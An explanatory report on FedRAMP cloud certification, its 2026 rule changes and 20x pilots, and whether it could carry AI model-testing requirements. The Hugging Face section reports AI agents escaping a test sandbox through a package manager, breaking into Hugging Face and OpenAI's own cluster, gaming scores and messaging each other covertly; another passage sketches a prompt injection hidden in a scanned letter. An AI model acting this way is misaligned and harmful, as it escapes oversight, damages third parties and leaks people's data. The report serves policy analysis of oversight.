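# FedRAMP as a Precedent and Vehicle for AI Model Testing Requirements

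## What FedRAMP is and how a cloud service gets certified

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the US government's program for checking the security of commercial cloud services before federal agencies trust them with government data. A cloud service is software, storage or computing power that a company runs on its own machines and customers reach over the internet, such as an email system, a payroll tool or a chatbot. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and shared services for the rest of the government, runs the program. Private firms with federal accreditation examine the services, FedRAMP staff review their findings, and each agency then decides for itself whether to use the service.

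Vendors also sell AI models to agencies as cloud services, so FedRAMP is an obvious place to ask whether a vendor should have to submit a model for outside testing before it can sell to the government. The program's history is also relevant. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, used FedRAMP as an example of a federal framework that started as guidance, quickly became a practical requirement for vendors, and later became law.

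### Why the program began

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) required agencies to protect their information systems to a degree that suited the information in them. This worked well enough for computer rooms that agencies owned, but poorly for cloud providers, because one provider's data centers may serve dozens of agencies. Each agency had to assess the same machines separately, so a provider with twenty agency customers could face twenty reviews of the same safeguards. Agencies also cited security concerns as a reason not to adopt the cloud, according to *Reforming FedRAMP* (2020), a study from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

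The Federal Chief Information Officer established FedRAMP in a memorandum of December 8, 2011. This official works in the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. According to OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024), the program was meant to speed up the use of cloud services and spare agencies duplicate work by giving them one consistent process whose results they could reuse. In the program's first decade, the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration formed a Joint Authorization Board, which set the minimum security requirements.

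By July 2024, according to OMB, agencies had reused existing authorizations "hundreds of times across over 300 offerings". That is a modest total for more than twelve years, and OMB wrote that the program had to grow until agencies could work with many thousands of services. The market had changed since FedRAMP started with infrastructure, meaning rented servers and storage, for which a large agency needs only a few suppliers. The same agency might use hundreds of specialized software tools, each from a different company and each needing its own assessment.

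### The 2022 Act and the 2024 memorandum

FedRAMP had no statute of its own for eleven years, until Congress passed the FedRAMP Authorization Act as part of the annual defense authorization bill, which became law on December 23, 2022. The Act, now sections 3607 to 3616 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code, established the program within GSA as a "standardized, reusable approach" to assessing cloud services that process unclassified information. Congress also created a FedRAMP Board, told OMB to define which services the program covers, and told agencies to rely on existing assessments.

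The Act's FedRAMP sections lapse on December 23, 2027, five years after enactment, unless Congress renews them. FedRAMP ran for a long time on a memorandum alone and could presumably do so again, but the law would no longer require agencies to accept one another's assessments.

OMB carried out its part on July 25, 2024 with memorandum M-24-15, which replaced the 2011 policy. The memorandum requires agencies to obtain and maintain a FedRAMP authorization for any cloud service that creates, collects, processes, stores or maintains federal information on their behalf. It excludes search engines, social media that agencies use under their own policies, systems that only one agency uses, and minor services whose compromise would pose a negligible risk. OMB also asked FedRAMP to automate its reviews and open new routes to approval, including one for services without an agency sponsor. FedRAMP 20x,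 the overhaul that GSA announced in March 2025, grew out of those instructions.

### Who decides what

The Act and the memorandum divide the decisions as follows.

| Body | What it decides |
|---|---|
| OMB | Which kinds of cloud service fall within FedRAMP, what agencies must do about them, and who sits on the FedRAMP Board |
| GSA | How the program operates and which private assessors get accreditation; in law, GSA's Administrator grants the certifications |
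| FedRAMP director | What level of risk is acceptable for a FedRAMP certification; the director heads the program office inside GSA |
| FedRAMP Board | The requirements and guidelines for assessments; up to seven senior officials, from Defense, Homeland Security, GSA and other agencies |
| NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology) | The underlying federal security standards, with which FedRAMP's requirements must be consistent |
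| Each agency | Whether to accept the risk of using a given service in its own systems |

The Board sets policy and, on OMB's explicit instruction, takes no part in approving individual services. That leaves the director with considerable power over what counts as secure enough. Pete Waterman was director in July 2026, according to a photo caption published with Kelley (2026), *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. But no one at FedRAMP, including the director, can order an agency to use a service, and an agency official who is uneasy about one can turn it down.

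### Certification, authority to operate, and the new vocabulary

Federal use of a cloud service depends on two decisions that are easy to confuse. A *FedRAMP certification* is FedRAMP's finding that the service has completed its security assessment. An *authority to operate* (ATO) is an individual agency's decision to accept the risk of using a system. A senior agency official, called the authorizing official, signs the ATO.

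FedRAMP certification covers the vendor's service, which may be only one component of the agency information system covered by an authorization to operate (ATO). The ATO must also address matters that certification does not settle, including how the agency configures the service, which staff get accounts, what data they load into it, and what else they connect it to. FedRAMP does not issue ATOs, and an agency may not use a certified service until it has an ATO at that agency.

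Until 2026 FedRAMP called its own finding an "authorization", which made it very easy to confuse with an agency's own authorization. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that far too many people, in government and outside it, took a FedRAMP authorization for "a blanket risk acceptance" covering every agency. FedRAMP proposed separate labels in January 2026, switched the labels on its website and public catalogue on May 4, and wrote them into the Consolidated Rules for 2026, the rulebook it published in June and expects to support until the end of 2028. The statute still uses "FedRAMP authorization", but its definition of that term begins with "a certification", so FedRAMP could switch to "certification" without waiting for an amendment.

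At the same time, FedRAMP replaced its Low, Moderate and High labels with four Certification Classes. The old labels came from FIPS 199, a federal standard that grades information systems by how much harm a security failure would do. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), Class B corresponds to Low, Class C to Moderate and Class D to High. Class A is a new transitional level for providers that plan to move up. Agencies should not authorize a Class A service for more than 12 months unless its provider is actively seeking a higher class. FedRAMP dropped the old labels for the same reason it dropped "authorization". Federal standards require agencies to assign an impact level to each of their own systems, and a vendor's product is not an agency system.

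### One service, step by step

Imagine a small company that sells an online tool for sorting and summarizing the letters people send to agencies about proposed regulations. The tool runs on servers the company rents from a large cloud provider, and it sends each letter to a language model that a third company developed.

**Level of data.** The tool would store federal information for an agency, so it falls within FedRAMP's scope. The letters contain names and addresses, but a leak would probably do limited harm, so the company aims for Class B. To handle medical or tax files, it would need Class C or D, which require more safeguards and more evidence.

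A company can find a sponsor, an agency that wants the tool enough to take it through the process, or apply to FedRAMP directly. The routes available depend on the type of certification. Sponsorship exists only under Rev5, the older type, which relies on written documentation of security controls from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. Direct application is the normal route under 20x, the newer type, and FedRAMP opened it for Classes B and C on August 31, 2026, according to the schedule in its *Propelling Change* (2026). The schedule also includes a temporary direct route under Rev5 for providers that lost their sponsor or hold an older preliminary status called FedRAMP Ready. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 applications after June 11, 2027.

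Suppose a transport regulator agrees to sponsor the tool, so the company goes through Rev5. FedRAMP (2026) has published the Class B application rules below, which Rev5 applicants may adopt now and must adopt from January 1, 2027.

**The boundary and the package.** Before it can apply, the company must be listed in the FedRAMP Marketplace, the public catalogue of services that are certified or working toward certification. It then draws its boundary, which defines the systems the assessment will cover. If the servers it rents are already certified, the company can build on that assessment rather than repeat it. For everything else inside the boundary, it assembles a package containing a description of the service, a record of how it meets each requirement, and a sample of the report it will later send to its agency customers. The NIST controls for Class B range from passwords and event logs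 to staff screening, fire protection and supplier vetting. Under 20x, the company would instead organize much of its evidence around Key Security Indicators, short statements of security outcomes that it must show it achieves.

**The assessor's examination.** An accredited private firm, which FedRAMP long called a third-party assessment organization or 3PAO, then examines the service and reports on whether the safeguards are in place and working. How independent such a firm can be of the company it examines is a separate question. The report must be no more than three months old when the company applies. The assessor can update an older report by examining only what has changed, but after nine months the company needs a new assessment. The company must also have checked its own package within the previous seven days, and it must submit the application itself. FedRAMP used to let assessors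 apply on a company's behalf but stopped because it had become unclear who was responsible for the contents.

When a company has a sponsor, the first ATO comes before the certification. The transport regulator's authorizing official reads the package, asks for more if necessary, and signs an ATO letter, which the regulator sends to FedRAMP over official channels. The official may want documents that FedRAMP does not need, while FedRAMP may want evidence in a particular form. FedRAMP warns that the company has to satisfy both, even where their expectations conflict. A company that applies directly skips this step, and only FedRAMP judges its package.

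**FedRAMP's review and the listing.** FedRAMP's staff review the package. The regulator has already accepted the risk for itself, so the director has to judge whether the assessment is good enough for officials at other agencies to rely on. If it is, FedRAMP grants the certification and updates the Marketplace entry to show it.

A fisheries agency that finds the tool in the FedRAMP Marketplace must still complete its own authorization to operate (ATO) before anyone there uses it. The agency reviews the security package and the company's guide to secure settings, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for its purposes, and sends FedRAMP a copy of the signed ATO letter.

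**Continuous monitoring.** The company's obligations last as long as its certification. Every quarter it must issue a report listing changes to the service, weaknesses it has chosen to accept, and security incidents, or attest that there were none. It can make routine changes without telling anyone, but it must notify FedRAMP and its agency customers 30 business days before a change that brings substantial new security risk. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a Class B provider now has one business day to make its first report of an incident with minimal effect on customers, while a Class D provider has 15 minutes for a serious one. FedRAMP now calls these duties "ongoing certification" because many people had come to think "continuous monitoring" meant monthly vulnerability scans. A provider that neglects these duties loses its certification. Agencies must also keep monitoring their own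 systems.

### The presumption of adequacy

By law, the fisheries agency did not have to repeat the examination that the transport regulator had already relied on. Before starting an assessment, an agency must check whether a FedRAMP authorization already exists and, if so, use the existing material as far as practicable. Section 3613 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code also says that the security assessment in a certified package "shall be presumed adequate" for use in an agency's ATO. Without this presumption, cautious officials would have a reason to start again, and the duplication of 2011 would return. OMB reads the presumption as applying to uses at or below the level of the certification, and only while the provider keeps up its monitoring duties.

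An agency can rebut the presumption that a FedRAMP package is adequate in two ways. The head of the agency may find a "demonstrable need" for security requirements beyond those in the package, or the agency may conclude that the package is "wholly or substantially deficient", in which case it must record its reasons. Congress also left FISMA unchanged, so the agency remains responsible for its own security whatever FedRAMP has found. Under FedRAMP's 2026 rules for agencies, an agency may not demand additional information or materials from a certified provider unless the agency head or a delegate has determined that there is a demonstrable need and has notified FedRAMP. Officials may still ask for clarification.

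The agency must presume that the assessment is adequate, but it still draws its own conclusion. The fisheries agency could accept that the assessment was sound and still decline the tool because it has less tolerance for the risks the assessment found. It cannot easily make the company go through the assessment again. The presumption covers only what the package covers, which is security controls and the evidence for them.

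### Model tests and CAISI

A model test examines what an AI model can do or tends to do, regardless of how secure the service around it is. A recent example is DualChem, which the data company Scale AI developed with a government partner. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be open to misuse, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

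The government partner was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of NIST within the Commerce Department that tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, and later renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on May 5, 2026. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, and by that date it reported completing more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Tillipman. In March 2026 it agreed to help GSA, FedRAMP's parent agency, evaluate AI for federal buyers, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The office has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence but is still better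 known by its older name. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

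## What the certification examines and what a model test examines

A FedRAMP assessor and a CAISI evaluator could examine the same chatbot and have almost no findings in common. The assessor studies the accounts, servers and procedures that keep federal data from people who should not see it, while the evaluator studies what the model produces when given a task.

Brian Conrad, a former acting director of FedRAMP, said in the spring of 2025 that the process checks only whether protections for federal data are in place, not whether hosted software works as intended, according to a paraphrase in FedScoop's *Could a FedRAMP rehaul usher in the US government’s AI age?* Conrad, by then an executive at the security company Zscaler, was talking about cloud software in general. A payroll tool that miscalculates overtime could earn a certification as long as it kept the pay records safe, and the agency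 would have to find the errors itself. A model test usually goes further than checking whether a product does its job, because evaluators look for abilities that no vendor advertises, such as writing working attack code.

FedRAMP has since rewritten its rules without widening them in this respect. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) contains 46 indicators under ten headings, including staff training, access management, logging, backups and supply chain risk. None concerns what an AI model writes or is able to do. The closest is an integrity indicator, under which a provider uses cryptographic methods to confirm that nobody has altered its systems. An assessor could use it to confirm that the model on the server is the one the provider meant to install, but the check would pass even if that model could help someone design a pathogen.

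### The same chat service in two reports

Staff at a benefits office might use a chat assistant built on a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) to summarize medical claims.

The assessor's report would cover the login system, the servers that run the assistant, the database of stored conversations and the people who maintain them. It would record whether staff log in with a phishing-resistant method, whether the provider encrypts the conversations, whether users at one agency can reach another agency's records, and whether the provider has tested its backups. A bad finding might be that forty engineers can read stored claims when only three need to, which the provider would fix by removing the others' access.

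A team evaluating the model's cyber capabilities would ignore the database and give the model difficult tasks, often with the product's safeguards switched off, to find the upper limit of what it can do. OpenAI (2026) reports that it estimates maximum cyber capability by running the evaluation without the classifiers that block high-risk activity in its products. One benchmark it uses, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring the model to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. The result is a count of solved tasks and perhaps an account of how the model solved the hardest ones. A biological evaluation would produce results more like the DualChem scores.

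| | Security assessment | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who is at risk | The agency and the people in its files | Anyone that a user, or the model itself, might attack |
| What a good result means | Outsiders would struggle to reach the data | The model could not do the dangerous tasks, even with help |
| Usual remedy for a bad result | Fix the configuration | Add safeguards, limit who gets access, or hold the model back |
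| What makes the result stale | Changes to the service | A new version of the model |

The official at the benefits office can infer little about a model's test results from the service's certification, or the reverse. A model too weak to solve any ExploitGym task could run on a server whose password is public, while a model that solves most of them could run in a well-secured service, where the medical claims would be as safe as the assessor found them.

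Test results for a model's tendencies, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request or stays within its assigned task, depend more on the product because a vendor can add filters and instructions that change how the same model responds.

### Where the two examinations meet

Some failures concern both the certification and the model test. In a prompt injection attack, for example, a claimant might hide a sentence in a scanned letter that instructs the assistant to copy other claimants' details into its summary. The harm would be a data leak, which FedRAMP covers, but the cause would be the model's tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear. An assessor can check the limits around the model, such as which files it can open and where it can send text. Measuring how often the attack works requires testing the model, and the rate may change with the next version.

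Data can likewise leak between customers in two ways. Ordinary software can fetch the wrong record, but a model can also repeat text from its training. If a provider trained its model on one agency's conversations, staff at another agency might be able to draw out fragments of them even if every password and encryption key worked as designed. The simplest defense is not to train on the data, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* contains that commitment. FedRAMP also made data separation one of its criteria when it gave ChatGPT Enterprise priority on its fast track for AI services.

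The third overlap is theft of the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A security assessment gives some idea of how hard the theft would be, and a capability evaluation shows how much it would matter. FedRAMP has only a weak interest in this theft because the program exists to protect federal data, and the weights are the developer's property. If the chat company calls a model that another firm hosts, an assessor of the chat company's service may have little reason to check how that firm guards the weights.

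NIST is covering part of this ground by writing control overlays for AI systems, which are versions of the SP 800-53 security catalogue adapted to a particular technology. The five planned use cases include chat assistants, AI agents working alone or together, and model developers. In its January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) starts from known kinds of attack on AI systems, matches them to existing controls, and adds advice on how to apply each control to a model. "Least privilege", the rule that people get only the access they need, would extend to models and the software that feeds them data. The candidate controls also include blocking the removal of data, detecting unauthorized commands and filtering outputs.

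One example in the outline is a tool that scans résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the first round of screening. NIST intends the overlays to address the cybersecurity risks to that tool while its owner trains, deploys and maintains it. Finding out whether it picks good candidates or treats them fairly would require a different examination.

The work is also late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline scheduled the first drafts for April to June 2026 and the finished series for 2027, if resources allowed. When NIST updated the project page on October 20, 2026, the January outline was still the latest document there. The page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order of September 29 told agencies to write "super intelligence"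 instead of "artificial intelligence". The first volume covers predictive systems such as the résumé tool, and the second covers chat assistants.

The overlay for developers could do the most to bring the two examinations together. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes to map SP 800-53 controls to CAISI's draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models, if resources permit. A developer could then use one set of records for both purposes. But organizations apply the overlays as they need, so FedRAMP's assessors would check them only if FedRAMP required them. Even then, the assessors would mostly check how well a provider protects its model and data, and someone else would still have to find out what the model can do.

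### Grok and FedRAMP High

The separation between security and model behavior is easy to defend in a worked example but harder to defend for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In early 2026 xAI was seeking certification at FedRAMP High, now Class D, with the Department of Agriculture as its sponsor. The company had to meet more than 400 security controls and undergo an outside assessment, a process that the accounting firm Schellman estimated could take a couple of years, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*.

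The complaints about Grok had almost nothing to do with those controls, and xAI could satisfy every control without resolving any of the complaints. In February, a coalition of more than 30 civic and public interest groups wrote to OMB for the third time, asking it to bar the chatbot. The groups listed racist, antisemitic, conspiratorial and false content, as well as sexually exploitative outputs. Officials at several agencies had also raised concerns about Grok's safety and reliability, according to a Wall Street Journal report that FedScoop cited.

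Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that a certification for Grok would "undermine public trust" in how the government adopts AI. FedRAMP hoped its new vocabulary would prevent this misreading of certification, but it is an understandable one. FedScoop described FedRAMP High as a sign that a tool is ready for the government's most sensitive work, and a department's sponsorship looks like an endorsement. The new labels may help officials who read the rules, but they are unlikely to help much with everyone else.

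The coalition's choice of OMB made sense, because its argument rested on the administration's own requirements for AI that agencies buy, which apply through contracts. Within the certification process, the Agriculture Department's authorizing official is best placed to act on the complaints, because that official can decline to sign the ATO. The Department of Health and Human Services, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management were already using Grok to varying degrees, and an Energy Department laboratory was piloting it. Even if the rules had allowed FedRAMP to refuse certification because of Grok's outputs, the refusal would have come after those agencies had decided to use or pilot it.

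### The Hugging Face break-in and the boundary

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had received its FedRAMP certification, at Class C, six months earlier, on January 9, 2026, according to its FedRAMP Marketplace listing. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that agencies could use ChatGPT Enterprise and its API platform, through which other software calls its models.

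The Hugging Face intrusion began while OpenAI was running a model test, ExploitGym, on several models with reduced safeguards. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal package manager, a system that supplies software components, that did. Agents exploited flaws in the package manager to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On July 10 one agent collected 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. From July 11 agents exploited previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they took some private data. Other agents worked on OpenAI's own network and had full administrator access to a research cluster by July 19. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible.

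Judging from how OpenAI describes its systems, the research environment almost certainly lay outside the FedRAMP boundary. The federal version of ChatGPT runs in separate workspaces, and agencies must send API requests to a dedicated government address. The agents compromised research infrastructure, and OpenAI reported no effect on customer data, product functionality or availability. If that is right, the assessor's findings on the federal service were as accurate in late July as in January. An assessor might still want to know whether the cloud secrets that the agents reached on July 19 could have given access to anything inside the boundary.

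A wider boundary would have helped to some extent. FedRAMP's indicators on limiting network traffic, restricting access and reviewing logs describe safeguards that the test environment badly needed. One OpenAI team had noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for each other, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident on July 5 did not understand that this was happening. An ordinary security assessment might have caught the package manager's route to the internet, though the agents got through using flaws that nobody had yet discovered.

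The rest of OpenAI's explanation concerns how the models behaved. Its investigators found that agents cheated to raise their scores, kept going on tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission and took on one another's goals. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had correctly answered any of 198 ExploitGym tasks, and those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on their improvised message board. FedRAMP's assessors do not look for these behaviors, but a good test of model tendencies might have found them earlier.

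The boundary can also keep out a test environment without keeping out the model being tested. The agents that did most of the damage ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released. The Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI makes its latest model family available to FedRAMP customers, so if it kept to that practice in July, agency staff could use the same model, with its normal safeguards on, from inside a certified service.

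Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, addressed the incident on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. He told companies that cannot fix a known, exposed flaw within days, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace", according to Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026). FedRAMP's new rules expect providers to start reducing the risk from the most serious flaws within two or four days, depending on the potential impact. Waterman announced no enforcement actions or removals. He addressed providers as possible victims of AI-driven attacks, which is a fair reading of his program's job. Faster patching would have been only a partial defense here, because the agents found several previously unknown flaws that had no patch.

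The case matters for any proposal to require model tests because the test itself created the danger. More tests of dangerous capabilities with safeguards off mean more places where a model could get out. A developer, CAISI or a private firm running these tests would need a secure environment, and someone would have to check it. FedRAMP's assessors already do similar work.

### Models that change every few months

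An agency can often buy the same model in several ways. FedScoop reported that in the spring of 2025, OpenAI's models reached agencies through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Anthropic had partnered with Amazon Web Services, Palantir and Appian to serve government users. Microsoft offered the government more than 1,800 models. FedRAMP certifies each cloud service separately, whatever models it carries, so different assessors may examine different services that run the same model.

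It would make more sense to organize model tests by model than by cloud service. A model's maximum capability depends mainly on its weights, so one capability evaluation could cover every cloud that sells the model. Tests of refusals and other behavior carry over less well, because each seller adds its own filters and tools. OpenAI's federal version of ChatGPT, for instance, searches stored copies of web pages instead of the live web. If a testing condition applied to each service separately, vendors would either repeat the same capability test for each cloud or need a shared record of results, filed by model and version, that every service could cite. A platform with 1,800 models could not reasonably submit them all, so the condition would need a threshold for which models must be tested.

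New versions are harder to handle. Under the older process in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, a provider that wanted to add a model to its AI service needed approval from the agency's authorizing official. An assessor planned the tests before the change and ran them afterward, though for small changes an official could accept a letter from the assessor instead. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) replaces most approvals with notices.

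| Type of change | Example | Provider's duty to notify |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, adding server capacity | None |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | A new AI capability that affects federal data differently, such as training on it | 30 business days before starting, again 10 business days before, then within 5 business days of finishing and of checking the result |
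| Change of Certification Class | Moving from Class B to Class C | Outside the notice system; needs a new assessment |

A new model is therefore an adaptive change, the same category as an operating system upgrade that needs careful handling. Replacing one model with another is presumably adaptive too, since FedRAMP puts like-for-like component swaps in that category. The provider decides which category applies and keeps records that FedRAMP can ask to see. The provider's notice must describe the effect on customers, the plan for checking the affected security measures, and any new risks or vulnerabilities it has identified. A conscientious provider might treat a jump in the model's hacking ability as a new risk, but the rule does not require capability results.

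FedRAMP (2026) said in February that it wanted most Rev5 providers to adopt the notice process by the end of the year, partly so the government could get the latest capabilities "without undue delay". Providers seeking a new 20x certification have had to follow the new rules since July 4, 2026. Those that already hold a certification of either type must follow them from January 1, 2027, with grace periods.

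The rule makes sense for data protection, because the conversations go to the same servers under the same controls, and a six-week wait for each new model would leave agencies with older tools than everyone else. It is backwards for model testing, because a new model is the one change that is sure to make the last result out of date. OpenAI described GPT-5.5 as among its most powerful models when it opened its federal service in April 2026. By July it had GPT-5.6 Sol, and in August it was preparing another model, Astra. If FedRAMP moved new models into the transformative category, the 30 business days' notice would give evaluators time to test them, but it would also take up much of the period in which each model is the newest.

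An agency cannot avoid the problem by staying with a tested version, because OpenAI's federal API does not offer older models. An official who signed an ATO in the spring after reading a thorough evaluation of GPT-5.5 could find by the autumn that staff were using a successor the evaluators had not tested. Under the 2026 rules, the agency could learn of the change up to 10 business days after the provider made it.

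## How the 20x overhaul changed the evidence FedRAMP accepts

A test report on an AI model can be out of date within months. FedRAMP had the same problem with its security evidence well before agencies started buying chatbots. To address it, the 20x overhaul has providers repeatedly run automated checks on their safeguards and submit the results.

### The written plan

Under Rev5, the central piece of evidence was the system security plan, in which a provider explained how its service met each control in the NIST catalogue. A plan for the highest level had to cover more than 400 controls. In a January 2026 proposal, FedRAMP described how one person wrote a narrative answer for each control and attached supporting documents, and another person read it all. The plan was not linked to the system, so if an engineer opened a firewall port, the plan still showed it closed until somebody edited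 the document.

The complaint dates back to at least 1990, when NIST reviewed agencies' computer security plans and could not tell whether they were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". FedRAMP quoted that line while arguing for its own reform, and added that the plans of early 2026 were at best a minor improvement on the template NIST published in 1998.

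In 2016 NIST and FedRAMP began developing a machine-readable format for the documents, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), but it did not help. FedRAMP processed more than 100 Rev5 certifications in 2025, and no provider used OSCAL.

Outside checks were also infrequent. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires a Rev5 assessor to examine a fixed list of controls every year and the rest at least once every three years, though FedRAMP now recommends examining all of them each time. FedRAMP has described a Rev5 certification as "a point-in-time assessment based primarily on a review of filed paperwork".

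### From controls to indicators

FedRAMP proposed the first Key Security Indicators on April 24, 2025. Each one summarizes in one line the purpose of a group of NIST controls. Under the original indicator on network traffic, for example, providers had to configure firewalls or proxy servers to limit traffic in both directions. For each indicator, a provider had to reach a final answer of true or false and support it with reasonable evidence, but could design its own method of checking.

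The proposal rested on the claim that automated checks could continuously do most of the security assessment for simple services built from a large cloud provider's standard components, if nobody had to write a narrative for each control. FedRAMP set out to test this claim.

FedRAMP has since revised the list. It dropped ten indicators that covered a provider's dealings with FedRAMP itself, such as incident reporting, and moved their content into ordinary rules, because pilot participants had found the arrangement confusing. It also reworded many others. The network indicator, for example, used to call for providers to configure their firewalls. The emphasis is now on checking, with machines under persistent review "to ensure they are appropriately configured to limit inbound and outbound network traffic".

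### One indicator from start to finish

The network indicator, Restricting Network Traffic, is one of seven that FedRAMP requires even at Class A. The benefits office's chat assistant handles medical claims, so its provider would need Class C. Suppose the assistant's servers need to reach only two outside destinations: the company that hosts the language model and a service that stores logs.

The provider would write an entry in its Security Decision Record, which has replaced the system security plan, and supply it both as readable text and as structured data. Under FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) and the certification rules, the entry would need roughly the following:

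- An explanation of the measures, here firewall rules that block everything except the two approved destinations.
- At least two automated methods of checking them. One script could read the live firewall settings and compare them with the approved copy. Another could try to reach a forbidden address from inside the service and record whether the connection fails.
- The cycle on which the checks run. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets a minimum of once every three days for a 20x service at Class C and once every seven days at Class B.
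- The results over time, with daily data for up to a year and summaries of the past month and year. Class C applicants need at least six months of history, or working mechanisms and a promise to supply it if the service is too new.

The first script verifies that the rule exists, and the second validates that it works. FedRAMP itself uses a firewall to illustrate this distinction.

The provider does most of the checking. It runs a minimum of about 120 rounds a year, compared with 12 for a Rev5 service of the same class. An accredited assessor examines every indicator once a year. FedRAMP tells assessors to look at the measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and warns them against relying on documents or screenshots. For the chat assistant, that means reading the scripts and confirming that the forbidden address is unreachable. The assessor's findings go into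 the same record, and the provider may reformat them but may not change their meaning. FedRAMP treats any entry the provider lets fall out of date as a vulnerability, to be fixed like a software flaw.

Some written narrative remains. Schellman, a FedRAMP assessor, reports that its staff now review scripts and code live, but that most providers are only partly automated. For those providers, the assessor has to write a detailed account of where the automation stops and whether its results are accurate.

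Some indicators also seem impossible to automate. One requires a provider to persistently review and demonstrate executive support for its security goals. The Class C rule calls for two automated methods per indicator, and it is hard to imagine two scripts that could establish this. However, the rules for the record let a provider show that a given measure needs no automation. Assessors will have to work out how these provisions fit together.

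### The two pilots

FedRAMP tried out the new evidence with volunteers before opening the process to everyone. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* calls the first round a proof of concept, and the second round tested whether the approach would work at a higher security level.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to September 2025 | November 18, 2025 to end of March 2026 |
| Level | Low (now Class B) | Moderate (now Class C) |
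| Who could enter | Any provider that met the technical limits | Providers that passed Phase 1, prioritized AI services, and certain compliance tools |
| Automated checks | "A significant portion" of indicators | At least 70 percent of indicators |
| Complete or qualifying submissions | 26 | 14 |
| Pilot certifications | 12 | 9 by April 27, 2026 |

Under FedRAMP's original proposal for Phase 1, a service had to run on a cloud platform that FedRAMP had already approved, use mainly that platform's standard components, and have completed either an agency ATO or a SOC 2 Type 2 audit within the past year. SOC 2 is a private-sector audit of a company's security controls. Submissions opened on May 30, 2025, and the first certifications followed in late July.

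FedRAMP then ran short of reviewers. It had reviewed only 13 of the 26 packages when the phase ended, and the government shutdown that began on October 1 held up the rest. The total of 12 certifications comes from a vendor's account, Knox Systems' *FedRAMP 20x Pilot*, because FedRAMP's recap gives only the number of reviews. According to MeriTalk, FedRAMP director Pete Waterman admitted that the program had not been ready for so many submissions and complained that "too many of them were not good enough".

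FedRAMP restricted entry to Phase 2 and aimed for ten certifications by mid-December 2025, but the start slipped until after the government shutdown. According to ExecutiveGov, the first three services, Confluent Cloud for Government, Meridian LMS and Paramify Cloud, received certifications on March 6, 2026. FedRAMP (2026) reported six more by late April. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports a requirement to automate at least 70 percent of indicators.

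The pilots are decent evidence that the approach is feasible. Companies built working automated checks, assessors examined them, and FedRAMP reached decisions on them, at both Low and Moderate. The pilots are also some evidence of speed, since the first Phase 1 certifications came about two months after submissions opened. But the reviews still depended on people, and 26 packages were enough to overwhelm the reviewers. The later rules also go beyond what the pilots tested, because Class C now calls for automated methods for every indicator.

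The Phase 1 participants were probably the easiest cases. The largest group sold tools for governance, risk and compliance, and Knox Systems observes that such companies already had automated evidence. A payroll company with fifteen-year-old software might find the same indicators much harder to meet.

Neither pilot could show whether the new evidence makes a service harder to break into. FedRAMP's goals for Phase 1 were to prove feasibility, speed up authorizations, encourage innovation and increase transparency. It had no comparison group of Rev5 services, and neither recap reports how many participants suffered a breach. A couple of dozen certifications over a few months would also have been too few to measure a rare event. FedRAMP nevertheless listed among its Phase 1 lessons that the indicators could replace yearly assessments while "improving confidence and overall security". The pilot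 collected nothing that could support the claim about security, though it might support the one about confidence.

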